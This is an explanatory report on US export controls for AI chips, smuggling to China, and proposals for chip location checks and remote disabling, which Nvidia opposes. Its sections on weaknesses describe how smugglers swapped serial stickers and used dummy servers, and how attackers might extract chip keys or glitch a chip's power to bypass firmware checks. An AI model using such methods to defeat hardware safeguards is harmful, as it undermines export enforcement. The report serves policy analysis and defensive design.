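# Nvidia's opposition to location verification and remote-disable requirements for AI chips

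## Why the location of AI chips became a political question

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have carried large numbers of them there. Many members of Congress want exporters to check where chips are after selling them, as a bill called the Chip Security Act would require. Some also want chips that will not start without permission. Nvidia has publicly opposed building such controls into its hardware, while Chinese regulators have accused it of already doing so in the H20, a chip it designed for Chinese customers.

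### The chips and the export rules

Training an AI model and running it for users both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A data-centre AI chip splits that work among thousands of small arithmetic units that calculate at the same time. Nvidia's chips are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because they were first used for video games. Server makers typically mount eight of them in one machine, and an AI company links hundreds or thousands of machines in a data centre. The total capacity, known as compute, limits how large a model the company can train and how many people can use it.

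American firms dominate the supply of AI chips, and the US government has used that position to slow China's military modernisation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for the most advanced AI models, both civilian and military.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces these export controls. It decides which goods need a licence and for which destinations, rules on applications, and investigates violations. Its rules still apply after the goods leave the US. A Malaysian company that sends a controlled server on to China without a licence breaks American law, even if the original sale to Malaysia was legal. Moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country barred from having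 it is called diversion.

The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has needed a licence for export to China since the first controls, and analysts use it as a unit of measure. Nvidia built the weaker H20 to fall below the export limits. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for it too. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

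The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China in December 2025, and BIS wrote the terms into a rule the next month. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their own users. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under these licences by November 2026. Chinese buyers most want the B200 and B300 from Blackwell, the generation after the H200, but Nvidia may not sell those chips to China.

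For most of this period, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence unless its parent was Chinese. BIS closed much of that gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule's timing to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

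### Where a shipment drops out of sight

Nvidia often doesn't deal directly with the company that ends up using its chips. It sells them to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other firms' parts to build servers and supply those servers to data centres and cloud companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the chain this way to a Senate committee in December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026).

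In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. One of them is a co-founder of the company. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). On paper the customer was a company in Southeast Asia, which Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald adds that servers of that value would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors allege that the buyer could not have stored or used what it ordered, and that brokers sent most of it on to China, some of it in unmarked boxes.

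Each party in such a chain can trace the chips only about one step. Nvidia knows which manufacturer bought them, and the manufacturer knows the delivery address. BIS has the export paperwork, but after that it depends on tips, investigations and occasional visits. Once the chips are overseas, "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Nvidia had by then said publicly that it could not track its products after sale.

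Site visits are an imperfect check on where servers are. In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also describes a recording from that December that, according to the indictment, shows a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

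Smugglers had used fake serial number stickers before. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other machines before an inspection.

### How much diversion there is

Criminal cases give the firmest evidence of chip smuggling, though most of the allegations have yet to be tested at trial. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have produced some guilty pleas and judgments but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. In a Florida case, the supposed buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, prosecutors say, Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse and replaced with the label of a brand that does not exist. Taiwanese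 prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. Huang himself told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Estimating the total number of smuggled chips from known cases takes a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI, a research group, made the most detailed public attempt in April 2026, using two methods. First, it listed alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 "H100-equivalents", since a Blackwell chip counts for more than one H100. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume each one sold. Combining the two estimates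 gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that width comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, and the same detected cases imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI also took its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

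Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's documented total, and the Megaspeed case is contested. Megaspeed is a Singaporean neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating. If every chip is accounted for, Epoch AI's documented total falls by about two-fifths. Epoch AI's simulation allows for this by letting the Megaspeed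 figure fall to zero.

So large-scale diversion is no longer in serious doubt, but its size is uncertain by a factor of five or more. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly calls diversion indisputable and its exact volume unknown.

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and let Alibaba and others use them over the internet, which was generally legal as long as the owner of the chips had no Chinese parent. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. A location check on a rented chip in Malaysia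 would confirm that the chip is where its owner says it is, but would not reveal who is using it.

### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. The report, carried by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice and five more in the server trade who knew of it. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the outer boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. The same sources said that BIS is typically involved, and sometimes the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Reuters could not establish how often agents had used trackers on chips or when they had started.

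Putting trackers in shipments is an old technique. In 1985, US customs officers put one in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft. Agents sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval, and the manufacturer doesn't always know about the tracker.

Smugglers know that the US hides trackers in some AI chip shipments. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers, and an affidavit in a 2025 prosecution quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look for them carefully. A tracker covers only a shipment that someone already suspects, and it stops being useful once a reseller finds it and throws it away. It also has nothing to do with how the chip works. Nvidia responded, in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), that it does not install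 secret tracking devices in its products, and nothing in the Reuters report contradicts that.

### Knowing where a chip is, and being able to stop it

The proposals in Congress would have the chip or its seller report the chip's location. Knowing where a chip is differs from being able to disable it remotely. This distinction is central to the dispute between Nvidia, its critics in Washington and the Chinese government, but people on every side have at times blurred it.

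Location verification means any method of checking whether an exported chip is where its seller or buyer says it is. For example, an inspector can read serial numbers in a data centre, or a computer can time a chip's replies to a signal. A chip that fails the check keeps working, and if it is already in China, where buying and selling restricted chips is legal, it will probably keep working for years. But investigators learn which buyer to question and whose next order to hold up.

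Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working or reduce its performance. Geofencing ties this control to location, so a chip works only in permitted places and shuts down if it fails a location check.

A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. By that definition, a kill switch that the owner cannot override is a backdoor even if the manufacturer discloses it. A location check need not be a backdoor, because the owner can know about it, run the software that responds to it, and keep full control of the chip. But the owner still has to trust that the software does nothing else, which is hard for a Chinese customer when the US government is demanding the check.

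In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and separate rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. He said that the technology for tracking was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Preventing a chip from starting would be technically harder, and he wanted to begin by asking the chip makers how they would do it.

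## How a chip's location can be checked, and how precisely

The tracking technology that Foster called readily available measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Shenzhen. Engineers call this exchange a ping, and the method is called ping-based location verification. It sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server but does not give its exact location.

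### Timing a chip's reply

The method needs trusted servers in known places, which researchers call landmarks, and a chip that can prove which chip it is. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this. Each one carries a secret number, its private key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature, but only a holder of the key can produce it. A cryptographic attestation is a signed message that proves a chip's identity and the state of its software. It differs from a company's written declaration about its chips, which is only as reliable as the company. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the machines handling their data.

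To check a chip, a landmark sends it a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so an earlier reply can't be reused. As long as the chip's key stays secret, no other machine can produce its signature. The exchange reveals which chip replied and how long it took, but nothing about what the chip is computing.

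The next step is to turn the delay into a distance. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne set out the calculation in April 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A signal that takes T milliseconds one way has come at most 200 × T km. A landmark times the journey in both directions, so for a round trip of t milliseconds:

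maximum distance = 100 × t km

This assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre. A stricter test uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no cable, radio link or satellite can beat:

maximum distance = 150 × t km

The stricter limit gives a wider circle around the landmark, but a chip outside it could not have replied in time by any means. However, it also fails more chips whose reported location is true. After testing this limit with real delays, IAPS estimated that chips close to a landmark would often reply too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time.

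### Two examples: Kuala Lumpur and Hanoi

Suppose export papers list a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must then be within 600 km of Singapore if the signals travel through fibre, or within 900 km if they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, so the reply is consistent with the papers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and more than 17 at the vacuum speed. The check therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China. The chip could still be elsewhere in Malaysia, or in Indonesia, but that matters less to an investigator looking for chips smuggled to China.

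Suppose a chip is recorded as being in Hanoi, and a server in that city gets a reply from it after 4 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 400 km away, or 600 km by the stricter test. Nanning, on the Chinese side of the border, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so the chip could be in either city. To rule out Nanning, the reply would have to arrive in less than 3.3 milliseconds, or 2.2 by the stricter test. Some Chinese border towns are even closer to Hanoi.

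A second landmark can help, such as a server in Vinh, a Vietnamese city about 260 km south of Hanoi and 540 km from Nanning. Assuming ordinary fibre, if that server gets a reply from the chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Vinh and cannot be in Nanning. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply, which sells location software, describes the general procedure. Each server's measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The servers also ping each other, which exposes any server with a false position.

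The task is easier in some of the countries where investigators have looked for smuggled chips, because they are far from China. Bangkok is more than 800 km from the nearest point in China, and Kuala Lumpur more than 1,800 km. South Korea is harder, since Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao. Taiwan is harder still, because the strait between it and China is less than 200 km wide in places.

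### Why a slow reply proves nothing

If the Singapore server had waited 30 milliseconds for its reply, the limit would have been 3,000 km, a range that includes Shenzhen. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Singapore, could also take that long to reply, because internet traffic seldom follows a straight line. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York that travelled through Stockholm and Munich, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. Congestion and the equipment inside a data centre add further delays.

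All of these make the chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is hardly any evidence that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) aptly compares the result to an alibi. A ping can show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

Deliberately slowing a reply cannot show that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, because the delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that a very wide circle, perhaps covering the whole globe, could itself be a warning sign. That is reasonable where legally located chips usually reply quickly, but on poor networks many of them would look equally suspicious.

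Repeating the measurement removes some of these false alarms. A follow-up to the IAPS paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark ping a chip about 20 times and keep only the fastest reply, which has the least added delay. The system would then compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persisted.

### Limits and estimates

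Figures for the method's precision range from about 10 km to 1,000 km, partly because some refer to the hard limit explained above and others to a statistical estimate.

To make an estimate, landmarks first ping each other. Because their positions are known, the pings show how far signals on local routes typically get in a given time, which is usually much less than the physical limit allows. The follow-up paper proposes fitting a curve to these measurements, so that about 95% of them fall below it, and using the curve to turn a chip's delay into a maximum distance. This makes the circles much smaller, but they are no longer guaranteed to contain the chip, because in about one case in twenty the true distance would be greater than the curve allows. GeoComply's claim that nobody can make a chip appear closer than it is therefore holds for the physical limit, provided the chip's key is secure,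 but not for this kind of estimate.

With enough landmarks, the estimates can be good. The follow-up paper cites 2022 research that located machines in Europe with a median error below 100 km using 80 landmarks, and got similar results in the United States using 450. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for it, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km).

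Europe and the United States have dense networks, however, and most of the chips in question are elsewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as an open question how accurate the method can be in and around the countries that export controls target. Accuracy matters most near borders. An error of 100 km is harmless in Kuala Lumpur, but could make a chip in northern Vietnam appear to be in China.

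### What the tests have shown

Supporters of location checks often mention that the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a successful prototype of a "rudimentary version", the CAIS Action Fund refers to working prototypes, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) refers to a demonstration. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the H100 demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. This suggests that a verification network could rent its landmark servers instead of building them.

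None of these four accounts includes the testers' names or the error in kilometres. The demonstrations are good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but weak evidence about the check's precision, and weaker still about whether it would work on an owner trying to cheat.

Alpay and Alpay published measured errors for other Nvidia chips, which they rented from cloud companies. For a B200, they timed connections to the machine from 169 internet probes around the world. They discarded one physically impossible result, which probably came from a probe whose registered position was wrong. The other 168 results placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre where the cloud company said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest probe got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 79 km from that probe.

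The same procedure could only place a V100, an older chip, within 270 km of its stated site, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. In another test, the researchers timed signals from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York, Tokyo and seven other cities, but not Reykjavik. These differences in precision come mostly from the distance to the nearest landmark, which a verification network would have to consider when choosing its sites.

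These experiments also identified the chip differently from the proposed system, which would ask it for a signature. The researchers measured tiny differences in how quickly parts of the chip reach its memory, which serve as a kind of fingerprint. The companies renting out the machines also had no reason to interfere, and Alpay and Alpay describe the technique as suited to cooperative hosts.

Google may have the largest working system for tracking the location of AI chips. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters in May 2025 that the company tracks its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the report is right, tracking is practical across a very large fleet. But Google owns the buildings and runs the network, so its task is easier than that of a regulator checking someone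 else's data centre in another country. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia has since developed an optional location tool.

A more demanding test is planned in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to install several kinds of monitoring on two servers, which hold 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute will try to break the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. One goal is to detect whether the chips are moved without authorisation. Lucid expects the work to take 18 months and says that scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips is an unsolved problem.

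### Other ways to check

Pinging is one of several ways to verify a location. The table uses estimates from IAPS and from Avellar and Grunewald where available.

| Method | Precision | Cost | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Tens to hundreds of km, depending on the nearest landmarks | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | The chip's secret key and the landmark servers |
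| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m with a clear signal | A receiver and antenna at each site | The satellite signal and the owner's equipment |
| Internet address | Usually the country, sometimes the city | Very low | Address databases and the owner's network |
| Site inspection | The exact building, on the day of the visit | High, since every visit needs staff and travel | The inspectors, the serial numbers and the export records |
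| Company declaration | An address on paper | Very low | The company and its documents |

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is by far the most precise of the electronic methods, but the signals often don't get through data centre walls. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and researchers have shown that they are cheap to fake. Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate. These could supplement pings at sites near a border, but the owner would have to install an antenna.

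An internet address is easy to look up and can expose a careless smuggler. But the databases that match addresses to locations are unreliable, and a chip's owner controls much of what an outsider sees of its network. IAPS considers satellite positioning and internet addresses adequate for companies that have little to gain from cheating, but not for a buyer with a strong motive to hide a chip.

A company's declaration is the weakest evidence, since a smuggler will lie. Checking it against invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs makes it more useful. Avellar and Grunewald still rate document checks low in effectiveness, because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. They think such checks would mainly work against less sophisticated smugglers, and would be most practical for confirming that American companies are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

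Site inspections can provide much stronger evidence, because an inspector can establish that a particular chip is in a particular rack, which no ping can do. But inspectors need to know which chips should be there, and BIS's records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over time rather than what is in a building now. Only certain approved foreign data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

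Inspectors can also miss a fraud, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. According to the indictment, one defendant in that case posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. The best confirmation would be to turn a chip on and have it produce an attestation signed with the same secret key it uses to answer pings.

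Video inspections are cheaper than visits in person. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera around a data centre, making unexpected requests to check that the footage is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections lower, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

They are more enthusiastic about asking owners to send in chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Owners would struggle to meet the deadline if their chips were already in China. The disruption would probably be small, since data centres replace some chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and BIS would need a central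 register of who owned which chip.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, alongside pings and site visits. CSET is less convinced. It compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged pings more robust than mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and other electronic ways of locating a chip. It considered pings and physical inspections the most feasible options.

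### Where pings fall short

A chip can answer a ping only when it is switched on and connected to a network. It is neither during shipping and storage, when many chips go missing, so the method offers little help then. It becomes useful once the chips should be running. If 2,000 servers were due to start work in Thailand in June and none has answered by September, there is reason to investigate.

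But chips may fail to respond for innocent reasons. They may be spares, the building may not have enough electricity yet, or the owner may keep the data centre off the internet for security. Owners who do this would need another way to comply, such as an audit.

The method's security also depends on the secret key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents indicate the key is inside the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to the chip, as a smuggler would have, could potentially extract the key. They propose identifying chips by physical fingerprints instead. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

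Landmarks also need protection, because a false measurement could let a chip in China pass the check. IAPS thinks a well-resourced opponent could sometimes make the system accept a false location even if the landmarks are trustworthy and the key is secure. It still expects the method to deter most smugglers, and it expects that adding a register of chips and their stated locations would make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone but a government.

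Location checks could be difficult to run at scale even if nobody cheats. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises the question of whether the method can handle millions of chips without too many false alarms. If 1% of honest chips repeatedly failed the check, a million honest chips would produce 10,000 false leads. Many of those chips would be in the same few data centres, so one visit might clear thousands of them, but the agency making the visits is short of staff.

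### What it would cost and what it would achieve

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a basic software system for catching smuggled chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A worldwide network would cost more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the table's range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and about half a percent of the value of the equipment in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

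Those amounts exclude much of the real expense, such as investigating leads, maintaining a register of chips and helping owners configure their networks. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems fairer than the low figures for servers alone. It expects pings to become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows, because extra pings cost almost nothing, while the cost per visit stays about the same. Industry groups dispute that the technology is ready for global use.

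CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. The leads would help considerably even if the checks showed only which country a chip was in. Fist told Reuters that BIS could separate exported chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look.

CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which reduce its net value and have received too little attention. It suggests letting companies try different ways to verify location before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. After that, a single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales.

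Researchers disagree about who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which already control the software and the keys. CSET would give it to an independent operator certified by BIS to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip maker that ran its own checks could have to report its own customers to the government.

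## What remote disabling would involve

A landmark server can estimate where a chip is without affecting what the chip does. Disabling the chip remotely requires a mechanism in the chip that can block its work, and someone other than the owner has to control that mechanism. The controller could send a shutdown command, issue licences that expire, or let the chip work only in certain places.

### Shutdown commands

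The most obvious design resembles the feature that lets people lock a stolen phone. The manufacturer or a government signs a shutdown message with a private key and sends it over the internet. The chip checks the signature and stops working if it is genuine.

A chip that stops only when it receives a shutdown signal will keep running if a smuggler blocks the signal or the network fails. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches a chip and can block any such signal.

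The command would therefore work best on honest owners who keep their chips connected, and those owners would also suffer from any mistakes. If an official entered the wrong serial numbers, legal chips would stop almost at once. A hacker who stole the key could stop every chip online. Nvidia has called kill switches a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

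### Operating licences

Researchers have mostly turned instead to designs in which a chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. The permission is an operating licence, a small signed file that lets the chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. Disconnecting the chip from the network doesn't help a smuggler, because the chip stops when its licence runs out.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a version called offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. The chip would not need an internet connection, since its owner could request licences by email and load them by hand. Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock some features of a processor, is a commercial precedent.

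Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version in detail. Each licence names one chip, has its own number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in roughly a week.

When the chip starts, it searches its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, is signed with a regulator's key, and has a higher number than the last licence used, so nobody can use the same one twice. The chip then records the number and begins work, subtracting each cycle from the licence's allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and searches for another licence.

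In this design, the regulator would use one key to sign the licences, and the chip maker would use another to sign the firmware, the built-in software that checks them. Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing customers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue licences. A thief could use the regulator's key to produce unlimited licences, or the chip maker's key to approve firmware with the check removed.

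A network failure would stop a chip only if it outlasted the owner's supply of licences. An owner with four weekly licences stored could run a chip for four weeks without a connection. But a smuggler could do the same, and owners might stockpile licences if they expected a cut-off. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before it issues more.

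If the regulator wrongly refused to renew a licence, the owner would have until the current one ran out to get the decision reversed. Losing every copy of the signing key would be much worse, because nobody could issue new licences and all the chips would eventually stop working permanently. The key holder would therefore need backups in several places.

Petrie and colleagues suggest spreading the power to issue licences among several governments. If a licence from any one government is enough, a chip stops only when all of them refuse, which protects owners. Requiring every government to sign would let any one of them stop the chip, making it easier to halt dangerous AI development.

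Another safeguard would let chips without a licence keep doing some basic work, such as running approved AI models or computing in small groups. But a loophole in those permanent permissions would be hard to close, because owners could decline the update that fixed it.

### Geofencing

In the geofencing that Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip contacts a trusted landmark and enters a restricted mode if it can't confirm that it is in a permitted area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes adding geofencing through firmware updates. It also suggests that a chip could shut down or alert the authorities after signs of tampering or "sustained unexpected movement". The aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though some may still work.

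With geofencing, a slow network reply could shut down a legal data centre, whereas the same false alarm would lead only to a phone call or a visit if slow replies just triggered an investigation. A chip kept off the internet would need a landmark on site or some other proof of its location.

Whoever runs the landmarks decides which places count as permitted, and could disable a particular chip by not answering its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous, so that an operator can't single out a chip, and letting chips trust landmarks run by different countries. But they acknowledge that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests.

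### What current chips already have

Nvidia's chips already contain some of the necessary parts. According to the company's product brief for a version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, a security component checks the firmware before the chip can start, a process called secure boot. The chip won't run firmware that isn't signed with Nvidia's key. Rollback protection records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older one. Similar checks keep unauthorised apps off iPhones.

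*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls secure boot an extreme form of throttling, since a chip that fails the check doesn't start. But secure boot tests only whether the software is genuine, not who owns the chip or where it is, and the approval does not expire.

To turn this into a licensing system, Nvidia would have to write firmware that reads licences, measures use and stops the chip when its allowance runs out. The H100 already has counters that could measure use, but Ansari notes that their designers meant them to find faults, not to withstand a cheating owner. The chip also needs protected memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie could not establish how much of that memory was free.

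Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced on some chips in 2021, because it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. The mining limits are a precedent, since Nvidia chose for its own reasons to restrict what customers could do with its hardware.

An update could in principle reach chips that Nvidia has already sold, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. That might persuade a cloud company in Malaysia, but someone running smuggled chips in China would have a strong reason to refuse.

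Remote disabling is also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, which can make a poorly protected chip accept unauthorised firmware. Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Smugglers already open servers to look for trackers, so they have the access they would need, but they may not have the skill. A mistake in signed firmware could be more damaging, because once someone found it, others could exploit it without special equipment.

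### Designs for stronger controls

More secure designs would require new hardware. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or licence was out of date. In the meantime, the US could put early firmware licences on chips exported to countries with a high smuggling risk. CNAS argues that none of this needs secret monitoring or an insecure backdoor. That may be true, but owners still couldn't override the module, and many foreign customers would object to that even if they knew how it worked.

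*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across each chip, because a single security module would give an attacker a single target. Each block would control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data. It would generate a random number, send it out for approval and work only after receiving a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

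Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be barely enough for each block once designers add protection against physical attacks.

The blocks would also make power failures more serious. Their allowance returns to zero whenever the chip switches off, so a data centre that lost both its power and its connection couldn't restart until new licences arrived. Petrie suggests delivering them by satellite link or on storage devices. He also acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

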